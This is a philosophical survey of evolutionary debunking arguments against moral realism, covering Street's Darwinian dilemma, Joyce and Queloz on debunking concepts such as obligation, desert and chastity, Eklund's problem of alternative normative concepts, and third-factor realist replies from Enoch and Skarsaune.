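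Koon gives three answers to the charge that the argument undermines itself. The charge lacks empirical support, and it shows an inconsistency only if the debunker is also a realist about reasons for belief. The third answer, which seems the strongest, is that the charge has an implausible consequence. Suppose a drug had impaired your judgement about every normative question, including what your evidence supports. If the charge were sound, learning this could never undermine your moral beliefs, because you would need some normative judgement to draw that conclusion. But surely you should be more worried in this case than if the drug had affected only your moral judgement.

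### Whether evolution does any work in the argument

Klenk (2017), in *Old Wine in New Bottles*, argues that the premise about evolution is unnecessary in Street's arguments against realists who think that moral facts are independent of our minds and cause nothing. He thinks the force of Street's dilemma comes entirely from a challenge that began in the philosophy of mathematics. In 1973, the philosopher Paul Benacerraf asked how humans could know about numbers if numbers are abstract objects with no effects on anything. Hartry Field later argued that if it is impossible even in principle to explain how our beliefs could reliably match some set of facts, we should be suspicious of any claim to know those facts.

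Klenk argues that a causal history cannot show that our moral beliefs have no other connection with the truth. The realists he discusses never claimed that moral facts cause our beliefs. They think we have some other access to those facts, perhaps through rational intuition. Klenk imagines a man called Bob who comes to believe that eating animals is wrong because the cover of Singer's *Animal Liberation* moved him. Bob's belief may still be fine if he also read the book and grasped good reasons in it. To rule out such access for everyone, a debunker has to show that nobody could have access to moral facts that cause nothing, and a debunker who can show that no longer needs to mention evolution.

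A debunker might instead try to show that evolution has often led people to false moral beliefs. A driver who knows it is five below zero has good reason to distrust a car thermometer that reads seven degrees. But someone who doubts all moral beliefs cannot rely on any of them to show that others are false. A debunker could rely on some moral beliefs to attack a few others, such as a xenophobe's belief that outsiders deserve to die, but this would not show that all moral beliefs are doubtful.

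Klenk seems right that the lack of causal contact is a large part of the difficulty for these realists. His argument does not cover realists who think that evaluative facts are natural facts with effects, since whether selection led our ancestors to notice such facts is at least partly a historical question. Koon also denies that one must know anything about a subject to learn that one's beliefs about it are unreliable. If you found out that a roulette wheel had chosen one of your beliefs, you would have a reason to doubt it whatever it was about, and Koon thinks the forces that shaped human morality were like a roulette wheel in the relevant way. The realists Klenk discusses would answer that intuition has corrected what those forces produced. Koon would not let them rely on intuition while its reliability is in question, but that restriction does not show that they lack the access they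 claim. The history still gives them something to explain, even if it does not refute them.

If Klenk is right, any creature with beliefs about causally inert moral facts, human or not, would face this problem, whatever its evolutionary history.

### The reasons of Street's creatures

Humans with the instincts of lions, bonobos or social insects would still take some things to count in favour of others. Like Darwin's bees, they would have normative concepts, but their judgements would differ from ours.

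Street argues that her antirealism does not depend on human values. A critic might object that she reached it using evaluative judgements that selection had contaminated, which would make it suspect. In reply, she imagines an alien investigator who recognisably has evaluative concepts but accepts entirely different judgements about what to do. This alien, she argues, could reach the same view on the same grounds, including the Darwinian dilemma.

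The adaptive link account offers an explanation of why creatures take things to be reasons at all. Street suggests that taking things to be reasons connects circumstances with responses far more flexibly than reflexes do. Her explanation mentions no independent truths about reasons. Someone could try to use this against the concept of a reason itself, but Street directs her dilemma only at the content of our judgements.

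## How a concept can be debunked when its beliefs are not

The philosopher Richard Joyce thinks that evolution casts doubt on our moral concepts as well as our moral beliefs. In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), he imagines a pill that makes people believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo. If you learned that someone had slipped you this pill, you would have to stop trusting that belief, even though Napoleon did lose. But evolution did not give anyone ready-made beliefs, so Joyce changes the example, as Sinclair describes in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*. The new pill makes people form beliefs about Napoleon, and random triggers in their surroundings determine which ones. Joyce thinks you should not trust these beliefs either.

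He compares natural selection to this pill. Without natural selection, he says, humans would not have the concepts of obligation, virtue, property, desert or fairness. Someone who learns this should suspend judgement about whether anything is obligatory, deserved or fair until they find solid evidence.

Street's dilemma concerns why people apply normative concepts as they do, whereas Joyce asks why they have moral concepts at all. The difference matters because, as Scarfone (2024) explains in *Evolutionary Debunking and the Folk/Theoretical Distinction*, a doubt about the origin of one judgement threatens only that judgement, while a doubt about the origin of our capacity for moral judgement seems to threaten them all. But as Sinclair points out, the origin of the capacity does not explain any particular judgement. Suppose a man thinks he ought to repay a loan. Evolution may explain why he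 has the concept of obligation, but he applies it here partly because he borrowed the money. Borrowing is not much like a random trigger, because if it creates obligations, his belief should depend on it. So Joyce has to assume that the other influences on moral judgement are also unconnected with the truth.

### What the pill undermines

Joyce holds that whatever undermines a concept also undermines any belief that contains it. Queloz asks why a pill that gave you the concept of Napoleon would undermine that concept. If the pill had given you the concept of a prime number instead, you could still check that only one and seven divide seven, so the pill would not matter. Napoleon is different because a pill could easily give you the concept of a person who never lived.

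Queloz concludes that the pill undermines the claim that Napoleon existed. The belief that he lost at Waterloo takes his existence for granted, so it becomes doubtful too, but the belief that you used to believe in Napoleon is unaffected. Joyce's principle therefore holds only for beliefs that commit us to the existence of something, and only when we have reason to doubt that it exists. Even then, the concept is sometimes worth keeping. Physicists know that there are no frictionless planes but keep the concept because it is useful.

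Queloz calls this kind of criticism epistemological debunking, because it discredits a concept by discrediting a claim its users are committed to. He distinguishes it from metaphysical debunking, which shows a concept does not match the structure of the world, and from ethical debunking, which shows we have reason not to think in its terms.

### False presuppositions and unnatural divisions

The claim that undermines a concept can be about value rather than about what exists. Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that anyone who accepts that an act causes offence by showing a lack of respect must also accept that it is rude. Since "rude" expresses disapproval, she thought facts could settle an evaluative question in this way. Eklund (2011) replies in *What are Thick Concepts?* that the same reasoning would show that overt displays of sexuality are bad, because they are lewd. People who reject the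 prudish view of sex behind the word "lewd" will not accept this. Eklund calls a thick concept objectionable when it somehow presupposes a false evaluative claim.

Eklund thinks that "lewd" truly applies to some behaviour, and that the false evaluation associated with it isn't part of what makes it apply. His evidence is that someone who rejects prudishness will object to "Mick isn't lewd" as much as to "Mick is lewd", because both suggest that she shares the prude's concern. If "lewd" simply meant "sexually explicit and bad for that reason", she could happily say that Mick isn't lewd.

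A genealogy can help expose such a presupposition by showing who introduced a concept and in whose interest. But the critic also has to deny the presupposed claim, and for this she needs other normative concepts. The critic of "lewd", for example, uses "bad" when she denies that sexual displays are bad. People can reject normative concepts one after another in this way, but not all at once.

Other concepts presuppose nothing false but divide things up in an unhelpful way. Nelson Goodman invented the concept "grue" to illustrate this. Things examined before some future date are grue if they are green, and things examined after it are grue if they are blue. All the emeralds anyone has examined are grue, since they are all green. But someone who expected emeralds to go on being grue would expect those examined after that date to be blue. Theodore Sider argues on similar grounds that a community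 could have only true and justified beliefs and still have the wrong concepts, because its concepts do not match the structure of reality.

Queloz shows how a genealogy could reveal this fault. Children who grow up partly in virtual reality might form concepts that suit virtual objects but fit physical ones badly. Learning where those concepts came from would give the children a reason not to rely on them outside virtual reality. An evolutionary critic could similarly argue that if moral concepts spread because they made people cooperate, any match between those concepts and divisions in nature would be a coincidence.

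But Queloz doubts that most normative concepts are meant to match nature. They mainly help people guide and coordinate what they do. The absence of weekends in nature is no reason to think less of the concept of a weekend. The criticism is more serious for realists who hold that moral words refer to a metaphysically privileged property of rightness.

### What people need a concept for

Queloz's ethical debunking starts from the question of what a concept does for the people who use it. People need particular concepts because of their concerns, capacities and circumstances, a combination Queloz calls a need matrix.

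His examples include the concept of probability, as the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey explained it in the 1920s. People want to find their way in the world, but they have a limited ability to discover the truth and often have to act while uncertain. Unlike an omniscient hiker, one who is fairly confident that she is on the right path needs a way to express how confident she is, so that she can compare her confidence with other people's.

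Once we have identified a need matrix, we can ask whether we share it. Some social scientists think the concept of honour arose among people who wanted to keep their property, especially livestock, but could do little to prevent theft and had no strong central authority to protect them. A herder might treat the theft of one goat as an insult he has to avenge, even if he loses more than the goat was worth, and his revenge would make other thieves more careful. Francesco Testini uses this hypothesis to show how a genealogy might debunk the concept. People who can rely on police and courts no longer have this reason to think in terms of honour, though their judgements about honour may still be true.

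People may have other reasons to use the concept of honour. Queloz mentions Kwame Anthony Appiah's view that honour has helped to bring about moral reform. The old reason may also still apply where people cannot go to the police, as among drug dealers. So a concept's origin can suggest what it is for, but we have to look at how people use it now to find out whether they still need it.

We can also ask whether a concept meets a need as well as it could. Even a herder who needs to deter thieves might do better with a concept less likely to start blood feuds. Queloz's own example is Quentin Skinner's history of liberty. People now mostly think of liberty as the absence of interference, but an older tradition thought of it as the absence of domination. A slave whose master happens to leave him alone has liberty in the modern sense but not in the older one. Skinner's history suggests the older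 conception would serve us better.

Finally, we can ask whether we object to the concern that a concept serves. Queloz imagines a young woman who has tried to live by the concept of chastity. She loses confidence that it came from God, and comes to suspect that it now mainly serves men who want to restrain women's sexual behaviour. She objects to this, so she has a reason to stop thinking about her life in these terms. The concept gradually influences her less, though doubt and guilt may sometimes return.

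She does not have to conclude that she was wrong about who was chaste. It is fairly easy to tell whether someone meets the standard, which is partly why the concept is so effective for controlling women. She can even accept that people who still use the concept know who is chaste, though she no longer wants that knowledge. The men have as much reason to use the concept as they had before, and hearing about its genealogy might only remind them why they like it.

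### Whether a concept can be at fault

Queloz argues that a concept can be debunked even though it is neither true nor false, because debunking something means discrediting it, and things can be discredited without being false. An examination is also neither true nor false, but people would lose faith in one if they learned that its designers meant it to keep out the poor.

A defender of chastity could make a better objection. If an act is unchaste, and unchaste acts really are bad, then the woman has a reason not to do it, whether or not she thinks in those terms and whatever the men want. Eklund makes a similar point about people who refuse to use evaluative words they dislike. If the facts entailed that an act was bad, refusing to say so would not change them.

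Queloz suggests in *The Ethics of Conceptualization* that reasons for giving up a concept can undercut the reasons for action that come with it, so the woman would not be ignoring a reason that still applied to her. This is plausible for concepts that belong to a particular way of life, such as honour among herders, but less so if chastity is supposed to matter for everyone. To answer a defender who believes that it does, the woman probably has to deny that unchaste acts are bad. Her concept would then have much the same fault that Eklund finds in "lewd", and the genealogy would serve to make her doubt an evaluation she had taken for granted.

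The different kinds of criticism can also conflict, since a concept that presupposes something false may help people live well. Queloz would consider each case separately, but he thinks that if any question has priority, it is the ethical one, because the pursuit of truth is itself one of the things people care about. In *On What Matters in Assessing Concepts*, Kazankov (2025) doubts that comparing epistemic and moral standards will resolve such conflicts, and suggests changing how people use language so that the standards conflict less.

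### Obligation, desert and reason

Nothing in evolution corresponds to the men in the chastity example, because natural selection has no aims. Learning that a concept spread because it helped our ancestors reproduce doesn't show that anyone uses it for a purpose we should reject. To show that, a critic has to study how people use the concept now. The concept's evolutionary origin is more useful for questioning what its users take for granted.

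Joyce's argument about obligation is an example. Harvard University's *The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism* (2022), a lecture handout on Joyce's earlier work, sets out the evolutionary account behind it. Kin selection and reciprocal altruism favoured animals that helped others, so something had to make them help dependably. A desire to help is not very dependable, since a person may want something else more, or be tired or distracted. Joyce thinks a belief that one is required to help, whatever one wants, would work better. People often fail to do what they believe is required of them, but the belief only has to be more dependable than the desire.

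The strongest version of the argument against obligation is probably this one.

1. Humans have the concept of obligation because believing that they were required to help others made their ancestors cooperate more dependably.
2. This belief would have had the same effect if there had been no obligations.
3. So humans would believe in obligations even if there were none.
4. We have no independent evidence that there are any.
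5. So we should suspend judgement about whether anyone has obligations.

Third-factor replies dispute the second premise, but Sinclair's discussion suggests a different reply, which concerns the fourth. Jo believes that the water in her pipes has frozen, and someone could explain her belief by saying only that the H2O in them has frozen. The explanation doesn't mention water, but since water is H2O, it gives us no reason to doubt her. If being obligatory consisted in some natural property, such as helping to sustain cooperation, an evolutionary explanation of our beliefs about obligation could likewise include what those beliefs are about. Joyce argues that no such identification works for morality, but this is a dispute about what obligation is, which evolution does not settle.

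Joyce also thinks that moral beliefs are probably false. Their origin cannot show this, just as the fact that a thermometer is stuck does not show that its reading is wrong. He therefore needs an independent reason to think that there are probably no moral demands. According to the Harvard handout, he relies on a version of Gilbert Harman's argument, which is roughly that we can explain people's moral judgements without supposing that there are any moral facts. But if this argument works, it supports nihilism without appealing to evolution.

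So evolution supports at most suspending judgement. Ruse (2009) opens *The Biological Sciences Can Act as a Ground for Ethics* with a stronger claim, which he made with the biologist Edward O. Wilson in 1985, that ethics is "an illusion put in place by natural selection". The evolutionary story alone does not support this. Someone who suspends judgement about obligations still has the concept of obligation, and may well need it. People still depend on one another and are still easily tempted, so they share most of the conditions that Joyce thinks gave rise to the concept. By Queloz's first test, Joyce's story counts in the concept's favour.

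Desert is more vulnerable, at least when people use the concept to say that a wrongdoer ought to suffer for what she did even if her suffering does no good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists retribution among the patterns of animal behaviour that natural selection often best explains. If an animal retaliated only when it stood to gain, others could exploit it by harming it whenever retaliating would do it more harm than good. It might do better if it felt that harm called for retaliation regardless, like the herder with the stolen goat. An evolutionary critic can then argue as follows.

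1. Someone who uses the concept of desert in this way presupposes that wrongdoing makes suffering fitting, whether or not the suffering does any good.
2. People find this compelling because a tendency to retaliate protected their ancestors from harm.
3. The tendency would have protected them whether or not suffering was ever fitting.
4. Nothing else supports the presupposition.
5. So people who use the concept take for granted something that they have no good reason to believe.

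Defenders of retribution will reject the fourth premise because, on reflection, it still seems wrong to them for a cruel man to live happily to the end. The critic will answer that this reaction has the same origin. Even if she is right, she has shown only that the presupposition lacks support. For Eklund, a concept is objectionable only if what it presupposes is false. She could try to show that the presupposition is false by arguing that nobody is responsible for their actions in the way that desert requires, but evolution does not settle that either. Joyce has separately argued against moral facts on the ground that they would require moral responsibility, but in *Some Concerns about Richard Joyce's Morality*, Jaquet (2025) finds this argument unpersuasive.

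Queloz's tests give mixed results for desert. Police and courts now do much of the deterring, so people have less need to believe that every wrong calls for punishment. But a society that cared only about deterrence might punish an innocent person, or punish a petty thief very harshly, to deter others. People who object to this need a concept that ties punishment to what someone has done. They may do best with a narrower concept of desert that limits punishment without implying that wrongdoers ought to suffer.

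For the concept of a reason, a critic could start from Street's suggestion that taking things to be reasons links circumstances with useful responses.

1. Natural selection favoured creatures that took some circumstances to count in favour of some responses, because this led them to respond in useful ways.
2. It would have done so even if nothing had really counted in favour of anything.
3. Our only evidence that anything does comes from judgements that arose in this way.
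4. So we have reason to doubt that anything is ever a reason.

This argument is much harder to accept than the other two, because its conclusion is that we have a reason to doubt. If nothing is ever a reason, the premises are not reasons to believe the conclusion. Koon's example of the drug suggests that someone might still rightly lose confidence in all her normative judgements at once. But losing confidence in her judgements about which things are reasons is different from giving up the concept of a reason. A critic who recommends giving it up has to think that something counts in favour of doing so.

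She could argue more cautiously that the concept presupposes reasons that are independent of everyone's attitudes, and that evolution leaves this presupposition unsupported. It is doubtful that the concept presupposes this. Two people can discuss whether the rain is a reason to stay in without having a view about realism. Street rejects realism and still talks about reasons, apparently without contradicting herself. If Street is right, her argument counts against a theory about reasons but not against the concept of a reason.

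The concept also does well on Queloz's tests. Anyone who has to choose between actions needs some way to weigh the considerations in favor of each. Rejecting the concept for serving an objectionable concern would require using it, since objecting to a concern means thinking that there are reasons against it. But this does not show that only the human concept could meet this need.

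## Rival concepts that could do the same job as ours

More than one concept might do the job of *ought*. Eklund explores this with a case he calls Alternative, in which a foreign community speaks a language much like English. Its members use "good", "right" and "ought" as we do when they decide how to act, give advice and lay blame, so their words have the same normative roles as ours but different extensions.

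Suppose a surgeon could save five patients by killing a sixth for his organs. Suppose also that our "ought" truly applies to sparing him, while the "ought" of people who speak another language truly applies to whatever saves the most lives. One of their surgeons kills the man, and we tell her she ought not to have done it. She has learned English and agrees. But she adds that, in her own sense of the word, she ought to have done it and our surgeons ought to be ashamed of letting five people die. She and we are both saying only true things. The philosopher Tristram McPherson calls this an alarming symmetry.

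If we ask which community has the better concept, meaning the one we ought to use, we are already using our own "ought", and the answer will presumably favour our concept. Members of the other community can ask the question in their own sense and get the opposite answer. We could avoid normative words and ask which concept is simpler, or which helps a community last longer. Those questions have answers, but the answers don't tell anyone how to live. If we add that people ought to prefer simple concepts, we are using our "ought" again. Eklund calls the question we were trying to ask the "further question", and he doubts that anyone can state it.

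The philosopher P. H. Nowell-Smith once asked realists a similar question: why should anyone do what is right? They can reply that people trivially should, because of how "right" and "should" are related. Eklund (2020), in *The Normative Pluriverse*, observes that this reply is less helpful once the foreigners have their own pair of words, because it is just as trivial that they should, in their sense, do what is right in their sense.

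### The ardent realist

Alternative is compatible with realism about value. There may be truths independent of everyone's attitudes about what people ought to do in our sense, and others about what they ought to do in the foreign sense. Eklund's target is what he calls the ardent realist, who thinks that reality itself favours some ways of valuing and acting. If a man does terrible things, she wants to say that he is getting something wrong, and she will not be satisfied to hear that he is wrong in our sense and right in his own.

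A defender of our normative concepts might say that they are privileged. Eklund (2026) argues in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts* that this reply faces a dilemma. If "privileged" is normative, people with rival concepts can have a counterpart of the word that truly applies to their concepts. If it is descriptive, the defender has to explain why that description matters to someone choosing a concept, and people with rival concepts can propose a different description. The defender could still insist that privilege exists although nobody can say what it is, but Eklund finds this desperate.

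The idea that reality favours something is a metaphor. In a review of Eklund's book, McPherson complains that Eklund never replaces it with a literal statement and names no philosopher who holds the view. McPherson also expects that many people who are not ardent realists will find the symmetry troubling. This seems right, since someone torn between two concepts wants a reason to prefer one, whether or not she thinks reality provides it. Eklund suspects that there may be no further question, in which case *ought* would be unprivileged, like the legal concept of an adult.

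### Normative pluralism

Justin Clarke-Doane, a philosopher of mathematics and ethics, raises a similar problem by analogy with geometry. According to Euclid's parallel postulate, exactly one line through a point not on a given line is parallel to that line. Geometries in which this is false are just as consistent as Euclid's. Mathematical pluralists think that each consistent geometry truly describes its own kind of points and lines, so once we know which kind we are discussing, there is nothing left to dispute. Clarke-Doane imagines that every consistent ethical theory is likewise true of its own properties.

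We can accept all the theories of geometry without having to choose between them, but a surgeon who accepted all the theories of ethics would still have to decide whether to kill a man or spare him. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, concludes that even complete knowledge of what we ought to do would not settle what to do. He thinks the remaining question is not factual and that we answer it by forming an intention.

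Eklund replies that the existence of many properties is harmless in itself. We can define a property that belongs to everything we ought to do except helping someone across the street on a Thursday. This property exists, but nobody has any reason to be guided by it. Similarly, a person who rejects utilitarianism can admit that some acts have the property of maximising happiness and still care about something else. A rival property becomes troubling only if some possible word refers to it and has the same normative role as our "ought". So Eklund argues that Clarke-Doane's pluralism, properly stated, raises the same challenge as Alternative.

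Eklund also doubts that Clarke-Doane can exempt the question of what to do, because the foreigners might have their own counterpart of "what to do". If settling what to do means making a decision, Clarke-Doane's conclusion is less surprising, since many philosophers accept that people can know what they ought to do and fail to do it. Clarke-Doane answers that his point is not about weakness of will, because a perfectly resolute surgeon who knew all the truths in both senses would still have to choose which of them to consult.

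### Whether a role can have only one extension

Realists can avoid the problem if they can show that Alternative is impossible. Perhaps a word's normative role is enough to fix what it refers to, an idea Eklund calls referential normativity and thinks is the ardent realist's best hope. The foreigners' "ought" would then have the same extension as ours, and their surgeon would be contradicting us. Schroeter and Schroeter (2021), in *Bad News for Ardent Normative Realists?*, show the idea's appeal by noting that it would let humans and intelligent spiders disagree directly about what is right.

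But the Schroeters doubt that the normative role of a word like "right" can determine its reference. That role consists of motives, feelings and ways of deliberating, whereas the reference has to settle which possible actions are right. They know of no general principle of interpretation that would derive the reference from the role, and a principle made up for normative words alone would be ad hoc.

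Golub's *Quasi-naturalism and the Problem of Alternative Normative Concepts* describes Ralph Wedgwood's attempt to fill this gap. On Wedgwood's theory, someone who judges that she ought to do something commits herself to intending it, and "ought" refers roughly to the property that makes such intentions correct. But the foreign surgeon also has a view about which intentions are correct. If her "correct" differs from ours in the same way as her "ought", the theory again assigns the two "oughts" different extensions. Wedgwood's defenders would have to show that intentions can be correct in only one relevant sense.

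Even if a concept's role did determine what it refers to, another community might have a concept with a slightly different role. Lau (2022), in *How to choose normative concepts*, imagines a concept much like blame but tied to somewhat different feelings and behaviour. Eklund calls this problem the embarrassment of riches. He suggests that ardent realists could reply that only one of the competing roles has a corresponding normative property. Drake (2020), in *Review of Matti Eklund, "Choosing Normative Concepts"*, points out that this would not be enough for them, because that role might turn out to be the other community's.

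McPherson (2018), in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, argues that fixing a concept's reference by its role does nothing to secure ardent realism. Lau gives a supporting example in which a capricious god has made it impossible for humans to use any normative concepts but their own. Our concepts would then have no competitors among humans, but this would not give them any authority. Lau doubts that human nature or evolutionary history would give them authority either, unless someone could explain why these matter normatively.

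According to Golub, McPherson breaks the symmetry directly, holding that some concepts are privileged because they refer to properties with genuine authority. He explains this authority in metaphysical terms. Eklund would ask whether "authority" is a normative word here, and his dilemma would arise again. Matthew Bedke, in another review of Eklund's book, suggests that ardent realists should focus on how normativity appears in thought, as having inherent authority. But the foreign surgeon may feel the authority of her "ought" just as strongly.

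### Whether some properties attract reference

Realists can also try to rule out rivals by appealing to the world. Our past use of the word "green" fits Goodman's property grue just as well as it fits green. One explanation of why the word refers to green is that green is the more natural property and therefore a better candidate for reference. Philosophers call this reference magnetism, and they call the properties that attract reference "elite".

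Billy Dunaway, among others, applies this idea to normative words. If one property is far more elite than any other that roughly fits how the two communities use "ought", both communities' words might refer to it, even though they apply them to different acts. In that case, at least one community would have many false beliefs about what it ought to do.

But according to Lau, Dunaway grants that several properties may be about equally elite, so none may be clearly the most elite. Clarke-Doane thinks that reference magnetism would not help even if one were. Suppose that everyone's "ought" refers to the same property. We could still describe another property that would guide us to do the opposite, and ask which of the two to follow. Knowing what "ought" means would not answer that question.

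In Eklund's example, two communities apply "tasty" to different foods, and one community's word refers to a more elite property because the foods it likes all contain a certain chemical element. Nobody would conclude that this community has better taste. Someone who uses eliteness to choose between rival concepts could reply that it matters more in ethics than in cooking, but she would have to answer Queloz's doubt that most normative concepts are meant to match nature.

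### Whether the choice is a practical one

Lau thinks people confuse two questions about rival concepts. The theoretical question is whether some concepts are privileged, and the practical question is which concepts to adopt. To answer the theoretical question, Lau recommends that the ardent realist look for a definition of privilege like the chemical definition of water as H2O, which neither repeats the word "water" nor changes the subject. Chemists could test their definition because they could already recognise water, but we do not seem able to recognise privileged concepts without relying on our own normative concepts.

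The practical question is easier to answer, because facts can settle what to do for people who have aims. If someone wants ice cream and there is some in the fridge, she has a reason to go to the fridge. Similarly, people who want to be able to trust their surgeons have a reason to use our "ought". But people who care only about the number of lives saved may have a reason to use the rival "ought", so this answer does not give the ardent realist what she wants.

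She could look for an aim that everyone has simply because they act. Lau lists six proposals for such an aim, including understanding oneself and meeting challenges. Philosophers have not agreed on any of them, and it is unclear what any of them has to do with whether a concept is privileged.

### One concept or two

Golub also argues that concepts with the role of *ought* can have only one extension, but on different grounds. Golub's quasi-naturalism adds two claims to expressivism: calling a judgement true is only endorsing it, and normative properties are natural properties, such as failing to maximise happiness. On this view, people who use a word with the role of our "wrong" have our concept of wrongness. When we ask what their word refers to, we are just asking which acts are wrong, and we have to answer by moral argument. If killing the patient is wrong, the foreign surgeon spoke falsely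 when she said she ought to have done it.

The surgeon can give moral arguments for the opposite conclusion. Golub accepts this but treats it as the familiar problem of moral disagreement, which every realist faces. Eklund replies that expressivism does not help explain why our claims would be the true ones.

Golub also points out that the same concept can refer to different things in different communities. Two societies may both use the concept of good manners to guide and criticise behaviour, although different behaviour counts as good manners in each. A realist therefore has to show that the reference of *ought* does not vary in this way.

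In a master's thesis, *Understanding the Alternative Normative Concepts*, Spiller (2026) argues that Eklund takes for granted a view about what makes one normative concept different from another, which Spiller calls the Fragility Assumption. This assumption is false on some serious theories of normative concepts, and on those theories the supposed alternatives are not alternatives. Spiller concludes that Eklund has to argue for the assumption before his challenge puts any pressure on realists.

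This seems a fair demand, but rejecting the assumption might not be enough. If the two communities could share one concept of *ought* and still truly apply it to different acts, as communities can with the concept of good manners, we would be no better able to say whose use of it should guide us.

### Whether Darwin's bees have a rival concept

Eklund can stipulate that his foreigners' words have different extensions from ours. Evolution gives some reason to think that similar creatures could exist. Darwin's bees and Street's social insects would be examples if their word for "ought" had a different extension from ours and they were not just mistaken about what they ought to do.

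Eklund distinguishes words that have a normative role by convention, as part of their meaning, from words that have one only because of what their users believe. In a community of convinced utilitarians, everyone might use the word "happiness-maximising" to decide what to do, but only because they believe it is right to maximise happiness. Someone who lost this belief could keep using the word with the same meaning.

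Suppose the bees have a word, "hively", for whatever serves the colony, and all of them act on it. Then one bee says, "Killing our brothers is hively, but we should not do it." If the others understand her and argue with her, "hively" is a descriptive word rather than a rival to our *ought*, and the bees act on it because they think they should serve the colony. If they have a rival concept, it is the one they express by "should".

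We can then look at how they respond to what she says about "should". If they think she is mistaken and give her reasons, this suggests that the connection between "should" and the colony is only something they believe. If they think she has not learned the word, as we might think of someone who called a married man a bachelor, the connection is probably part of the word's meaning, which is some evidence that they have a different concept.

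The test is not conclusive, because competent speakers can be wrong even about the defining features of what they discuss. The Schroeters mention the example of a man who does not realise that arthritis is always a disease of the joints, but whose word "arthritis" still refers to arthritis. Whether the bees' "should" applies to the same things as ours therefore depends on what fixes a word's reference. Richard Boyd holds, roughly, that a moral word refers to the natural property that regulates how people use it. Frank Jackson holds that it refers to whatever makes its users' most deeply held moral beliefs true. These views have different consequences for what the bees' "should" refers to.

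| What fixes the reference of "should" | What follows if a bee says "We should kill the drones" |
|---|---|
| Its normative role | She contradicts a human who denies it, and one of them is wrong. |
| The natural property that regulates its use | She probably says something true, and the human does not contradict her. |
| Its users' most deeply held moral beliefs | She says something true if the belief about drones is among the deepest. |
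| The most elite property that roughly fits its use | She contradicts the human only if the same property attracts both words. |

Natural selection could produce creatures with rival concepts if the reference of a normative word depends on how its users apply it. If normative role alone fixes reference, selection could still produce any number of strange moralities, but all the creatures with a word for *ought* would be talking about the same thing.

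A realist does not face both evolutionary worries at full strength. If a normative word refers to whatever regulates its use, humans and bees are both mostly right about what they should do, each in their own sense. Street's puzzle about how evolved beliefs could match the truth then largely disappears, but we have to ask why we should follow our concept and not the bees'. If humans and bees instead share a concept, there is no rival, but Street's puzzle remains.

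Street raised the worry about rival concepts against naturalists such as Boyd. She argued that if two communities use "good" in different senses, nothing independent of their attitudes makes either sense better. Timothy Williamson answers that both communities may still be stating truths that do not depend on anyone's attitudes. Clarke-Doane agrees, but thinks that knowing all about the wrong "ought" would be practically as bad as having false beliefs about the right one.

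Selection might also have changed the role of the bees' concept. Arabella Buckley thought ants had no sympathy for individuals. If the bees were like that, they might not feel remorse or accept excuses. Their "should" would then differ from ours in role as well as in extension, so Alternative would not quite describe them. But we would still have to choose between our concepts and theirs when deciding what to do about the drones.

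Lau, who has some sympathy with ardent realism, thinks a realist might reasonably stop looking for a neutral proof that her concepts are privileged. She could trust them as long as they serve people well and have a respectable history. But Lau counts evolutionary pressure among the suspect histories, along with power struggles and interference by aliens. To trust her concepts on these grounds, a realist would have to show that human normative concepts owe something important to influences other than natural selection.

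## Third-factor replies: why evolved beliefs might still match value

A realist may not need to find influences on our values other than natural selection. Several realists accept that selection shaped much of what people value and that noticing truths about value gave our ancestors no advantage, so they give up the tracking account. They still deny that the resulting beliefs could be true only by luck.

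A barometer falls before a storm although neither causes the other, because a drop in air pressure causes both. In the same way, a single fact might explain both what evolution led people to value and what is valuable. Replies to Street that rely on such a third factor have roughly this form:

1. Natural selection led human beings to value X.
2. X is at least somewhat good.
3. So human beliefs about value tend to be true where X is concerned, even though selection never favoured anyone for noticing that they were true.

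Biology supports the first premise, but the second is a claim about value, and versions of the reply differ mainly in which claim they use.

### Survival, pleasure and rights

David Enoch, a realist who holds that normative truths cause nothing, argues in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* (2010) that realists must explain why our normative beliefs correlate with the normative truths. His own explanation, as the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2010) describes it, relies on survival and reproduction being good. They only have to be better, for the most part, than death and infertility, perhaps because they make other goods possible. They do not have to be the highest goods, or good in every case. Evolved creatures will tend to value whatever helps them survive and reproduce, so if survival and reproduction are good, the creatures will tend to value good things.

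Enoch thinks this is enough because the correlation he has to explain is weak. No realist claims that moral intuitions are infallible, and people who start roughly right can improve their beliefs by removing inconsistencies and drawing analogies. Hayward, in *Non-Naturalist Moral Realism and the Limits of Rational Reflection*, doubts that these methods lead to the truth. Reflection favours views that are coherent and free of conflict, and Hayward sees no reason to expect moral truths of the kind Enoch believes in to be like that. If Hayward is right, Enoch can explain why people are right to want to stay alive, but not why thinking hard about punishment should bring them closer to the truth about it.

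One coincidence remains, which is that the things selection favours are good. Enoch doubts that selection could have favoured anything except survival and reproduction. He adds that one coincidence is better than many, and that other evolved abilities, such as mathematical reasoning, also depended on luck. He thinks an unexplained coincidence makes a theory somewhat less plausible, but that the theory may still be more plausible than its rivals.

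Selection always favours reproductive success, but creatures achieve it by valuing very different things. A male lion that kills another male's cubs promotes his own reproduction. The claim that survival is good doesn't specify whose survival should matter to whom, which is what Street's lions and humans would disagree about.

Pellegrino (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking of Normative Realism. Not a Real Threat for Realists*, tries to show that the match between belief and value is less fragile than it looks. The argument assumes that normative truths supervene on other truths, meaning that two situations cannot differ in value unless they also differ in some other way. If so, Pellegrino argues, most of our normative beliefs are true both in the actual world and in worlds very like it. But supervenience guarantees only that a belief that is true here stays true where the relevant facts are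 the same, not that it is true here in the first place.

Knut Olav Skarsaune's version relies on pleasure and pain. In *Darwin and Moral Realism*, he considers the claim, which he calls P, that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad for the person who feels it. In terms of reasons, if something would hurt you, that is a reason for you to prevent it. P leaves open whether anyone else has a reason to prevent it.

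People pursue what they enjoy, so our ancestors who enjoyed nourishing food, sex, social status and the welfare of their children would have pursued these things more vigorously than others did and left more offspring. They also came to think of these things as good. If P is true, and pleasant things are usually good, they were mostly right. According to Skarsaune, selection made particular things pleasant, which both made them good and led people to value them. It did not make pleasure itself good. Skarsaune follows Enoch in calling this kind of explanation "pre-established harmony", Leibniz's term for how God had supposedly coordinated mind and body in advance.

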